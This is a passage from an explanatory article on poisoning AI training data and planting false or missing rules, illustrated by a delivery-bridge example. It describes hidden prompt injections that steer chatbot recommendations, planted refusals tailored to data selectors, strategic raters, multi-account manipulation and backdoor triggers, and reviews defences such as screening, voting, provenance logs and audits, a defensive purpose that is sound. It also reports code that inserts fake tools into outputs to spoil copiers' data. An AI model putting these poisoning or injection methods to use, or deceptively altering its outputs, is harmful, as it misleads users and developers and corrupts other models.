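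Planted text can also make a model avoid something without training it. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave chatbots 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents covered one brand, and one of those four contained a hidden instruction to recommend it. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini ranked the brand in its top two in 40% of trials, up from 17%, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 54% to 8%. When Paeng also tripled the document's length and added persuasive claims, Opus never chose the brand in 50 trials, although removing the document would have left it at 28%.

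A company could therefore hurt a competitor by planting clumsy advertising for the competitor's brand. The user would notice nothing, because Claude never refused and just recommended other brands. The attack changes Claude's answers without changing what it has learned, so the brand recovers as soon as the document drops out of the search results. It still shows that companies have a motive to mislead an AI. Paeng cites a Microsoft report that 31 companies in 14 industries had used hidden prompts on web pages to manipulate AI recommendations.

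### What is on record

One deployed product has contained something close to a planted false example. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool in March 2026. The security company Trend Micro found that the code can insert descriptions of nonexistent tools to spoil the data of competitors who record the traffic. A setting turns this on or off, so it's unclear from the code alone how often Anthropic used it. In its February statement, the company had said only that it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit copying without making them worse for customers.

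A September advisory from US agencies recommends that developers subtly alter responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. But it is difficult to identify imitators without also flagging honest customers. If a developer has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to imitators, and its detector catches 90% of the imitators' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it would give altered answers to 21,600 imitators' accounts and nearly 10,000 honest customers' accounts.

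| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Showing summaries in place of full reasoning | Deployed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Inserting fake tools to spoil copied data | Present in Anthropic's released code, extent of use unknown |
| Hiding text on web pages to promote one's own product | Microsoft reported it at 31 companies |
| Altering reasoning so that copies perform worse | Demonstrated in experiments, recommended by US agencies |
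| Altering one's own text to spoil fine-tuning | Demonstrated in experiments |
| Hiding text to suppress a competitor's product | Effect demonstrated, use as an attack merely possible |
| Planting a false prohibition in a rival's model | Possible, with no documented case |

The last row calls for some caution. An imitator that found planted refusals might well take them for the original developer's real ones, and it couldn't complain without admitting to copying, so a case could easily stay secret. On the other hand, refusals are among the easiest answers to find in copied data, and an imitator can delete them all before training. A developer that planted false prohibitions would then have achieved nothing, except that the imitator would have deleted the real refusals too.

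### When lying stops paying

Many contributors want only to make the learned rule suit them, not to break anything. Suppose five delivery firms each report the highest speed, in km/h, that they consider safe on a narrow bridge. Their honest reports are 50, 50, 52, 54 and 54. If the developer averages them, the limit is 52. The last firm would prefer 54, and can get it by reporting 64.

If the developer takes the median, which is the middle report, the limit stays at 52. The last firm wants a higher limit, but it can change the median only by reporting less than 52, which would lower it. A firm at 50 wants a lower limit but can only raise it. The firm in the middle already has the limit it wants. A rule like this, where no firm can do better by lying whatever the others report, is called strategyproof. This result depends on each firm preferring a limit closer to its own, a condition that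 Hervé Moulin analysed in 1980. When the choice is only between allowing and forbidding something, taking the median amounts to a majority vote.

Preference comparisons are harder to protect because answers differ in more than one way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rater can exploit this. In a version of its example, one rater cares only about how detailed an answer is and another only about how cautious it is.

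| | Detail | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 |

If both raters are honest, answer A has a total value of 1 and beats B, which has 0.75. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

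Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing training method, a single strategic rater can leave the model with almost none of the value it could have had by pretending to care intensely about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about. In the worst case, this happens no matter how many honest raters there are.

With k raters, any fully strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most 1/k of the best achievable satisfaction, which is a tenth for ten raters. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic result about voting. When voters may rank three or more options in any way they like, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule fails when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second fails when both options are bad. This result doesn't apply to speed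 limits, because they lie on a line and each firm wants the limit to be near its own preferred point.

These are worst cases, and a proposed method does better under extra conditions. It estimates separately how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error around every estimate, and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the policy that would do best if the true medians were as unfavourable as the margins allow.

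A rater can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates may shift the median. But the gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the limit. The limit on the model's shortfall from the best possible policy has two parts, which grow with √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters. Adding raters shrinks the first part and enlarges the second. Going from 10 raters to 40 without enlarging the second part would take 16 times as many comparisons from each rater, or 64 times as many in total.

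The guarantee also requires each rater's comparisons to cover every kind of behaviour the model might learn, since a lie could push the model towards any of them. A rater's value for an answer has to be a weighted sum of known features, and the model has to be able to vary each feature independently. This last condition looks doubtful for prohibitions. An answer can't be a complete refusal and also contain detailed instructions, so a model can't refuse more without instructing less.

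Other researchers have designed payments that make honesty more profitable for raters than lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these payments often impractical, and a fee seems unlikely to satisfy a rater whose employer could gain millions from a changed rule.

### Saboteurs and extra accounts

Strategyproofness removes the reward for misreporting what one wants, but a saboteur may not need to misreport. If a rival wants the cars to be uselessly slow, it can replace the last firm's report with a sincere 0. The average falls to 41.2, while the median falls only to 50. That protection comes from the median's resistance to extreme values and would be the same if the 0 were a typing error. Three saboteurs among the five firms could set any limit they liked. Kleine Buening and colleagues accordingly treat strategic raters as a different problem from attackers who corrupt a share of the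 data.

The definition also assumes that each participant reports once. Suppose the last firm keeps its honest report of 54 and opens two more accounts, each reporting 64. The reports are now 50, 50, 52, 54, 54, 64 and 64, and the median is the 54 it wanted. With six extra accounts, the limit would be 64. A well-funded company could easily run seven accounts, since the campaigns against Claude allegedly used thousands. Unless the developer checks who is behind each account, the median protects it only from participants who report once.

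These guarantees also don't cover what a supplier leaves out. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, the developer decides in advance which comparisons each rater will judge, and the rater can lie only about the preferences. The haulage company is in a stronger position because it chooses which drives to record and which recordings to hand over.

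## Which defences find or limit false and missing rules?

A developer can limit how much the haulage company's drives count, even if it cannot stop the company from choosing which ones to hand over.

### Capping what one source can prove

The learner on the bridge map raised its probability of a closure from 1% to 71% after five avoidances because it assumed that nobody avoids an open bridge on purpose. Suppose it instead allows a 5% chance that a source will fake a closure by driving exactly as if an open bridge were closed. Any set of drives from that source is then at least 5% as probable if the bridge is open as if it is closed. The drives multiply the odds of a closure by their probability if the bridge is closed divided by their probability if it is open, so one source can raise those odds at most 20-fold (1/0.05).

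If the source sends n drives that all avoid the bridge, the factor is

1 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.335ⁿ)

because an imitator always avoids the bridge, while an honest driver avoids an open one on 33.5% of trips. One drive gives a factor of 2.7, five give 18.5 and ten give 20. Five drives now raise the probability of a closure from 1% to 16%, and a thousand raise it only to 17%.

A second independent source can multiply the odds by 20 again, raising the probability to 80%, and a third raises it to 99%. But this works only if each source's honesty is independent of the others'. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single company runs all the accounts and uses them to fake a rule. The odds can then rise at most 100-fold, however many accounts agree.

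| Sources that avoid the bridge | Probability of a closure if the sources are independent | Probability if there is a 1% chance that one company runs them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 45% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 50% |

*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) found a similar ceiling for police identity parades. It assumed that witnesses normally pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that in 1% of parades some bias leads them to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even with bias in only one parade in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three, because ten unbiased witnesses would rarely all agree.

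A driving record with no crossings can be suspicious for the same reason. If honest drivers cross even a closed bridge on 5% of trips, a source that never crosses raises the odds of a closure by a factor of 14.6 after six drives. After a hundred drives the factor falls to 1.1, because by then the source is probably an imitator. But a careful imitator would add an occasional crossing, so the developer can rely only on the general limit of 20 on this factor.

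The cap also limits how far a source can hide a real rule. If the learner assigns a 5% chance that a source will behave as if a real closure did not exist, that source can cut the learner's odds on the closure by at most a factor of 20. A cut that large would lower a 99% probability of closure to 83%.

The cap works badly for rules that only one honest source can teach. If a mining company's lorries are the only vehicles on a site, the learner will never assign a real closure there a probability above 17%, so the cap meant to guard against false prohibitions makes it miss a real one. The 5% is also a guess. At 1%, a single source could raise the probability to 50%.

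### Screening the examples

The cap assumes that the developer trains on everything and discounts it. Many developers would rather find and delete the bad examples. *SAGE* does this for images by comparing each one with a few that an expert has checked. In its standard test, the checked set contained 22 images: two clean images from each of ten categories and two known to be poisoned. The method gives more weight to checked images that more closely resemble the new one, and it deletes the new image if at least half of the total weight comes from poisoned images.

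Against attacks that each planted 500 poisoned images among 50,000, the method found at least 480 of them on average. It deleted 1.5% to 2% of the collection, and 35% to 51% of the deleted images were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Results were worse for attacks that use a trigger, which still worked on 13% to 46% of test images. The method also needs somebody to find two poisoned images first, which can be hard. In an earlier study that *SAGE* cites, professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that were subtly altered but correctly labelled.

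Planted text can be even harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and 100 planted ones. Most filters caught none of the planted examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which combines the share of planted examples caught with the share of flagged examples that were in fact planted. A perfect filter would score 1. The planted examples looked like the rest because they contained nothing harmful or garbled. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), poison survived all 11 data-cleaning methods tested, including some that used full knowledge of the attack.

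A developer also has to decide how much data to delete without knowing how much is poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) estimates the amount from the data, which combine images and text. In one test, 20% of the examples were poisoned and the method removed 20.07% of the collection, including every poisoned example. With a different attack, it found all the poison when 10% of the examples were poisoned, but only 3.4% of the poison when 20% were. It can also miss small sets of poison. That is a serious weakness here, because Al Mamun and colleagues needed only 20 planted refusals among 10,000 examples to block a narrow subject.

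### Suppliers who write for the selector

Developers often collect more examples than they need and use an automatic selector to keep those that look most useful for training. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, asked whether a supplier could shape harmful records to score well with such a selector. In their main tests, about 10% of the records in the pool were poisoned, and the selector kept the top-scoring 15% of the pool.

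One data selector kept about 18% of ordinary planted refusals, slightly more than chance. When the supplier tailored the refusals to the selector, it kept about 91% of them, and they made up more than half of the selected data. A model trained on that data refused 94% of harmless test requests, up from none, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The selector made the attack much stronger than it would have been if the model had been trained on the whole pool.

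Switching to another selector is only a partial defence. One selector kept 14% of the shaped refusals but about 55% of the planted false facts and all of the planted insecure code. The selector that favoured the refusals kept none of the insecure code.

The team's defence starts with an audit of suppliers. If a supplier provides a tenth of a pool of 10,000 records and the selector keeps 1,500, about 150 of those would come from that supplier by chance. An exact test shows how unlikely a much higher count would be. But the test would also flag an excellent honest supplier, so a person has to review the result. The audit also depends on knowing who the suppliers are. When the attacker spread the poison over six of them, the audit caught only 17% to 48%, depending on the type of poison and the strictness of the test.

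The second part of the defence needs no names. It ranks every record with two selectors that tend to disagree and counts only the worse rank, so a record in the top 2% for one and the top 60% for the other counts as top 60%. The share of planted false facts that got through fell from 54% to 10%, and the insecure code disappeared. The method kept 96% and 90% of the valuable clean records in the two tests, compared with 51% and 60% for switching selectors. It still worked fairly well when the attacker knew both selectors.

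Ren and colleagues did not test this defence on planted refusals. It could plausibly work, because they found a selector that doesn't favour them. But if that selector gives low scores to refusals in general, it would also reject honest refusals that teach real prohibitions.

### Searching a finished model for poison

An auditor who receives a finished model may have no training data to screen. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests what such an auditor can find, using a collection of about 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In most of them, a trigger makes the model misbehave, for example by answering harmful requests or labelling them safe. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for, but not whether there is a trigger or what it is.

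The simplest method worked best. The researchers added about 24,000 random words and the real trigger, one at a time, to some 150 test prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. These results are optimistic because the researchers had made sure the trigger was on the list. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found it.

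A high score also doesn't prove that somebody planted a trigger. One model labelled harmful prompts as safe with 97% of the random words, so almost any word would have looked suspicious. Such a model is unfit for use whether or not somebody planted a trigger.

Some of the models turned negative whenever the conversation concerned a particular person, without needing a specific trigger word. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the collection, because a search through words fails unless the auditor already suspects that the person is the trigger. A planted refusal to discuss a political party or a competitor's product also depends on the subject rather than a specific word. The detectors that Al Mamun and colleagues tried also missed such refusals.

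Developers have checked finished models for some years, with mixed results. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several OpenAI models through the company's service. OpenAI's checks blocked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when the training data contained a few harmful answers. When the data was politically slanted, the checks blocked GPT-4o mini but let GPT-4o through, although it had learned a significant bias.

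### Letting many models vote

None of these methods can guarantee that an attack has failed. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a method that can guarantee this for a single answer. It divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or deleting one example can affect only one part and therefore one vote.

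Suppose there are 100 parts, and 70 models vote that a request is safe while 30 vote that it is unsafe. In the worst case, each change turns one vote from safe to unsafe. After 19 changes the vote is 51 to 49, so the result survives any 19 insertions or deletions. A twentieth could produce a tie. Editing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Unlike most defences, this one also covers omission attacks, because it counts deletions the same way as insertions.

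The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table shows results for 50,000 photographs in ten categories. In the *SAGE* tests, an undefended network of another design reached about 95% accuracy on the same photographs.

| Parts | Photographs per part | Accuracy | Changes that at least half the answers provably survive | Training time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
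| 50 | 1,000 | 70% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 56% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45% | none | 5 hours |

Using more parts allows a larger guarantee in principle, but the weaker models disagree more, which shrinks the winning margin. Dividing the data does much less harm if the developer trusts the photographs and doubts only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the photographs and only the labels need dividing. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was 89%, and half the answers provably stayed the same when 392 labels were changed. A developer who gathers requests for a safety filter and pays outsiders to label them might likewise trust the requests and doubt only the labels.

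The guarantee is stated as a number of examples, but one supplier may provide thousands. If the haulage company sends 500 drives, the formula will spread them over nearly all of the 100 parts. *COPA* (2022) applies voting to policies learned from recorded behaviour and keeps each whole recording in one part, so that a long drive counts as one example rather than one for every action in it. A developer could also put everything from one supplier in the same part. The 70 to 30 vote would then survive 19 dishonest suppliers, though a single company could exceed that limit by opening more accounts.

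### Voting on what a language model writes

Voting is harder to apply to a language model, because one changed token can alter everything that follows it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token in turn. They also distinguish between changing an answer and forcing a particular harmful one. Suppose 40 of 100 models vote for "You" as the first word, 35 vote for "To", and the other votes are scattered, with none for a certain harmful word. Changing three votes could make "To" win, which may be harmless, but making the harmful word win would require changing at least 26.

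In one experiment, 500 small models learned to choose the right software tool for a task, each from 100 of 50,000 examples. In the typical case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid choice. The models picked the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without training. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running all 500 models at once removes the delay but not the extra computing. Retraining only the last few layers of each model made answers about six times faster but cut accuracy to 54%.

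The researchers also divided preference comparisons into 20 parts. They could guarantee for only 26% to 55% of requests, depending on the model, that the answer would not begin like the unsafe one after nine changes to the data. When they instead asked how many of 100 requests an attacker could corrupt with the same nine changes, at least 92% stayed safe. This limits widespread damage, but a saboteur targeting one subject needs only a few requests to go wrong.

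Voting did better against a practical attack than the guarantees imply. With 10% of the comparisons poisoned, voting reduced the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learner needs n examples to get a case right, a collection of N examples can withstand a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, voting with the best learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, but rare rules would still be hard to protect. If a rule appears in one example out of 10,000, a learner needs roughly 10,000 examples to see it even once, so a million examples could withstand only on the order of a hundred poisoned ones.

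### Changing one name and asking again

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives another reason to doubt that an algorithm alone can protect a narrow subject. It proves, in a simplified model of learning, that learners treating each group of similar cases separately are open to attacks on a single group. The paper suggests having people check the finished model on varied, carefully labelled cases instead of relying only on an algorithm.

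Testing with paired prompts is a form of this kind of check that takes little effort. The tester writes two requests that differ only in one name or subject and compares the answers. Al Mamun and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by replacing Stanford with another university in otherwise identical résumés.

Average refusal rates are far less sensitive than paired requests, since refusing every request on a subject that makes up 0.1% of traffic adds only about 0.1 percentage points. To tell a rate of 2.1% reliably from one of 2%, a developer would have to send roughly 300,000 requests to each of two versions of the chatbot. With pairs, a handful of requests may be enough. If the name made no difference and the model refused only one request in a pair, either request would be equally likely to be the one refused. In ten such pairs, the refusals would all fall on the same name about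 once in 1,000 times. A tester who checks thousands of names should require twenty such pairs, which would all match by chance about once in a million times.

Testers can also find a missing prohibition by comparing pairs of harmful requests that differ only in a name or subject, and looking for one that makes the AI stop refusing. For a car, the equivalent is a simulation with two identical bridges at different places on the map. The car should treat them alike unless the developer knows that one is closed.

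The tester still has to think of the right subject. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a program that can help. It gets a model to list subjects it avoids, uses each one to find more, and then checks the list by making requests. A subject counts as refused if the model declines at least half the time. The program relies on the model being able to name what it refuses, so it might miss a refusal learned from twenty examples.

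A developer also can't tell from an unequal result who caused it, because ordinary caution can look the same as sabotage. The developer may not need to know the cause to fix the fault, but will need to when deciding whether to keep buying from a supplier.

### Rare rules look like planted ones

Suppose a bridge is closed only when the river floods. Of 1,000 recorded drives, 12 are on flood days, and all 12 take the ring road. A saboteur adds 12 drives that avoid the bridge on foggy days, when it is open. Both groups are small and show drivers giving up a fast route for no reason visible in the recording. A filter strict enough to delete the fog drives will probably delete the flood drives too. If it does, cars trained on the remaining drives will correctly use the bridge in fog but will also try to use it during floods.

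*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) calls how to tell exceptions from noise a key question in data cleaning. It compares filters that delete an example only if every one of several classifiers flags it as wrong with filters that need just a majority. Unanimous filters throw away less good data but keep more bad data, while majority filters balance the two errors more evenly.

In *SAGE*, the method wrongly deleted about 200 clean images when it had checked clean images from every category. That number rose to between 1,500 and 2,200 when the researchers chose the checked images at random, so that some categories might have none. Real examples of a rule that no expert thought to check would also be at greater risk of wrongful deletion.

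Filtering raters has a similar effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping raters whose answers were inconsistent flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the new verdicts may be better, but a routine quality check had still changed what the data forbids.

Voting can lose a rare rule even if nobody deletes the examples that teach it. If 20 examples teach a prohibition and the data is split into 100 parts, with one model trained on each, at least 80 models are trained without any of those examples. They will probably outvote the rest, and the certificate will guarantee that a small attack can't change the wrong answer. Robust imitation and robust DPO share this weakness because they also give less weight to examples that disagree with the majority or stand out from it.

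How strict a filter should be therefore varies by subject, depending on how much harm each mistake does. If driving onto a flooded bridge is 100 times as harmful as a needless detour, deleting a suspicious group of avoidances makes sense only if the developer is more than 99% sure that somebody planted it. For most chatbot subjects the two harms are closer in size, so a stricter filter is easier to justify.

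### Writing rules down and asking why

A developer can ease the dilemma by getting some rules from sources the demonstrators don't control, such as a road authority's list of closures in the case of the haulage company. If the list wrongly includes only 1 in 1,000 open bridges, a listing can multiply the odds of a closure by 1,000, which raises its probability from 1% to 91%. Adding the drives of a single supplier can bring the probability to 99.5%. For a chatbot, testers can also use a written policy to choose which requests to try, and a developer can use it to protect the matching examples from the filter.

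Written sources cover only the rules that somebody can write down. A list can confirm that a bridge is closed in floods, but it is less help in deciding how fast to cross in a side wind.

The developer can also ask demonstrators why they behaved as they did. An honest driver who avoided the bridge because of its toll can say so, which removes a false inference. A saboteur will say that the bridge was closed. An imitator would give the same answer as an honest driver at a closed bridge, so the answer can't lift that source above the 20-fold limit. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people often form an opinion only when asked for it, so a rater may invent a reason without lying.

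Questions are most useful for the examples that a filter would otherwise delete. The flood and fog case has only 24 of those, and each answer is a claim about a particular bridge on a particular day, which the developer can compare with other drivers' accounts. The developer could also send a trusted driver over the bridge on the next foggy day. One crossing would disprove the false rule, but testing the flood rule this way would be too dangerous.

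## What do provenance checks prove, and what do they miss?

Drivers' accounts of a foggy day are useful only if the developer knows whose recordings they explain and whether anybody has changed them. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from, who supplied it and what has happened to it since. It can expose a forger, but it does little to stop a supplier from sending authentic recordings of some drives and leaving out others.

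### From a recorded drive to a trained model

Suppose a lorry's recorder saves a drive along the ring road. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone who has the original hash can therefore check whether a copy of the file is identical.

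A hash doesn't show who made the file, because anyone can calculate it. The recorder therefore signs the hash with a secret key, and the developer checks the signature with a matching public key. Without the secret key, a forger can't produce a signature that passes.

The developer then records the drive in a log. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Such a log is append-only, meaning that people can add to it but can't rewrite it unnoticed. Whoever keeps the log could still alter an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it, so an outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. If a worker later crops a video or corrects a label, the new version gets its own entry with that worker's signature.

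Finally, the developer records which entries went into each training run and signs the finished model's files. If a car later refuses to use an open bridge, an investigator can use these records to trace the model back to the drives near that bridge and the companies that signed them. Customers can use the model's signature to check that nobody swapped the files in transit, but they can't use it to check whether the model was poisoned before it was signed.

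### What a signature leaves open

A buyer of driving data might want to know four things about it.

| Question | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the recording? | Which key signed it, though not who controls that key |
| Has anybody altered it? | Nobody has changed it since the signing |
| Is it accurate? | Nothing, since the signer may have invented it |
| Is the collection complete? | Nothing, since a missing recording has no signature to check |

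Even accurate recordings can mislead, as the haulage company's detours around an open bridge do.

Content credentials, which attach signed information about origin and edits to a photo or video, have the same limits. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, warns that this information alone can't show whether the content is true.

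Documentation can cover some of what signatures leave out. A data statement describes a dataset so that users can judge where what a model learns from it will apply. It could state who chose the routes, how many drives the supplier recorded and how many it handed over. But these are the supplier's own claims, and signing them only makes them harder to deny later.

### What governments advise

The NSA and its partners recommend most of the procedure above, including signed originals, signed revisions and an append-only database. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, abandon the run and audit the database. The agencies also suggest that buyers require dataset and model providers to certify that their products are free from known compromised data, but this certification doesn't cover poison that nobody has found yet.

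NIST lists provenance records among the protections against targeted poisoning, and also suggests using them to protect a dataset after filtering. This stops later tampering, but a log that starts only then doesn't record what the filter deleted. An investigator could not tell whether the filter had removed the only evidence of a flood closure.

Data from the web is harder to protect. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison an image collection for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. If the collection's curator publishes a hash of every image, users can discard any that have changed. Hashes don't help if an attacker poisons the data before it is hashed. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month, and an attacker who edits pages just beforehand could get false text into as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The agencies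 therefore suggest copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

Pages collected from the open web usually have no trusted original to compare with. The agencies suggest checking whether websites agree instead, for instance by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. A true rule that only one site mentions would fail this test. The agencies advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist.

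### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act makes some of this advice a legal duty for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems' safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks meant to manipulate training data. The article doesn't specify signatures, logs or audits.

Article 15 also requires these systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities. A haulage company with a contract to supply drives may not count as unauthorised. The sentence about data poisoning doesn't mention unauthorised parties, but a regulator would still have to decide whether handing over only some genuine recordings counts as an attack.

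The duty was meant to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and manufacturers may keep selling new units of the same model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change. Retraining can introduce new poisoned data, so it matters whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

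Article 15 will not apply directly to most robots or cars. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to its own regime, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements for it that apply by 2 August 2028. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation.

### Proving what a model trained on

A log of the data doesn't prove that the developer trained on that data. A customer or regulator may want evidence that nobody added extra examples or left out the safety examples.

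*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes proof of learning, an early approach. The trainer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier repeats parts of the training and checks that the results are close to the saved copies. If a forger can construct a second history that passes but leaves out an example, the check can't establish whether the model trained on that example. A developer could then present a history without the planted refusals.

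In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) made such forgeries harder by using a hash of the whole dataset to set the order of the training examples. Altering one example reorders all the others, so a forger can't plan a false training history around that change. They also found that a model fits its training examples unusually well just after seeing them. With a small language model, the verifier could use this to detect when the trainer had skipped 5% of the data in one part of the run.

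These tests added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. But they would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few parts of the run, so they could not detect a planted backdoor. They also didn't cover reinforcement learning, and the trainer had to show the verifier its confidential data.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a stronger check. A program running alongside the training signs a fingerprint of the model and its data at every update, and repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the results match. With this check, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer. In tests, the program almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when the amount was large enough to matter for poisoning.

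However, the researchers spread the tampering evenly over the run. If a trainer tampers with only one update, repeating 1% of all updates has about a 1% chance of catching it. The chance of catching at least one tampered update reaches 95% when there are about 300 of them. Al Mamun and colleagues went through their data 100 times, so a trainer who hid the twenty planted refusals in one update per pass would tamper with 100 updates and have a 63% chance of being caught. The system also depends on the trainer being unable to alter the signing program, even though it runs on the trainer's own computers.

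A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove something about secret data without revealing it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then ask questions about the data, such as how many refusals mention a certain political party, and the developer can no longer remove any of those refusals before answering.

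Proving a whole training run this way takes too much computation for large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves properties of the finished model. The auditor picks the test inputs only after the developer has committed to the model, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds, counting only the operations the paper covered. An auditor might use this kind of proof to test a secret model on paired requests.

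Contributors sometimes want to check, without the developer's help, whether a model was trained on their data. Membership inference guesses this from how the model responds to a text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this isn't proof, because nobody can measure how often the method would wrongly flag text the model had never seen. A contributor can get better evidence by hiding a canary, such as a random string, in the text before publishing it. If the contributor picked the string at random from 1,000 equally likely ones, a model that wasn't trained on the text would have only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking it as the most familiar. A model that shows no sign of the canary may still have been trained on the text, because models don't memorise everything.

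### What catches each kind of manipulation

| Manipulation | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| An outsider forges a drive in a supplier's name | The signature check |
| A supplier invents a drive and signs it | Toll records, road cameras or another driver's recording |
| A supplier picks genuine drives that mislead | A log of all its drives, including those it did not pick |
| A supplier stages detours for the recorder | Records of what its lorries do at other times |
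| A supplier withholds drives | An audit against an independent list of journeys |
| One company uses many accounts | Checks on who owns the accounts |

Inventing a drive is harder for a supplier if the secret key sits inside a tamper-resistant recorder and never reaches the supplier's computers. The supplier could still feed the recorder false location signals, so the developer should compare some drives with outside records.

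The same recorders make extra accounts more expensive. If each key belongs to one registered vehicle, a company needs seven lorries to pose as seven drivers. A large haulier already has them, so the developer should group keys by the company that owns the vehicles. Shell companies can hide shared ownership, but common bank accounts, addresses or staff may reveal it.

Websites need the same check. If one person owns thirty sites, a caption that appears on all of them has only one source. An attacker can also publish a false caption once and wait for honest sites to copy it.

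### Recording drives before anyone selects them

A developer can't tell from the drives it received how many others the supplier left out. One solution is for the recorder to number every journey when the engine starts and send the recording's hash to an outside log as soon as the journey ends. If the supplier later hands over journeys 1 to 40 without 12, 19 and 31, the developer can ask what happened to those three. The supplier can't substitute a more convenient drive either, because its hash wouldn't match.

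Continuous recording also makes it harder to mislead the learner with staged detours. If the recorder runs on every journey, the haulage company must either stop using the bridge or let its crossings be recorded.

But even a complete log is no evidence of a real closure if the company delivers only on the near side of the river. So the developer also needs to require drives on which breaking the rule would be an advantage, such as deliveries for which the bridge is the fastest route.

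The developer doesn't need to know the rules to find such tasks. It can have the learner plan many trips and look for routes the learner would use but no demonstrator had any reason to. Assigning those trips to suppliers at random prevents any one supplier from choosing the evidence. For a chatbot, the developer could list tempting requests near the edge of what is allowed and send each one to writers at several firms.

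### Auditing for missing sessions

A supplier can switch the recorder off, so the developer also needs an independent list of journeys, which could come from toll payments, fuel purchases or customers' delivery receipts. A developer that pays people to compare answers can spot missing records more easily, because it already knows which comparisons it sent them.

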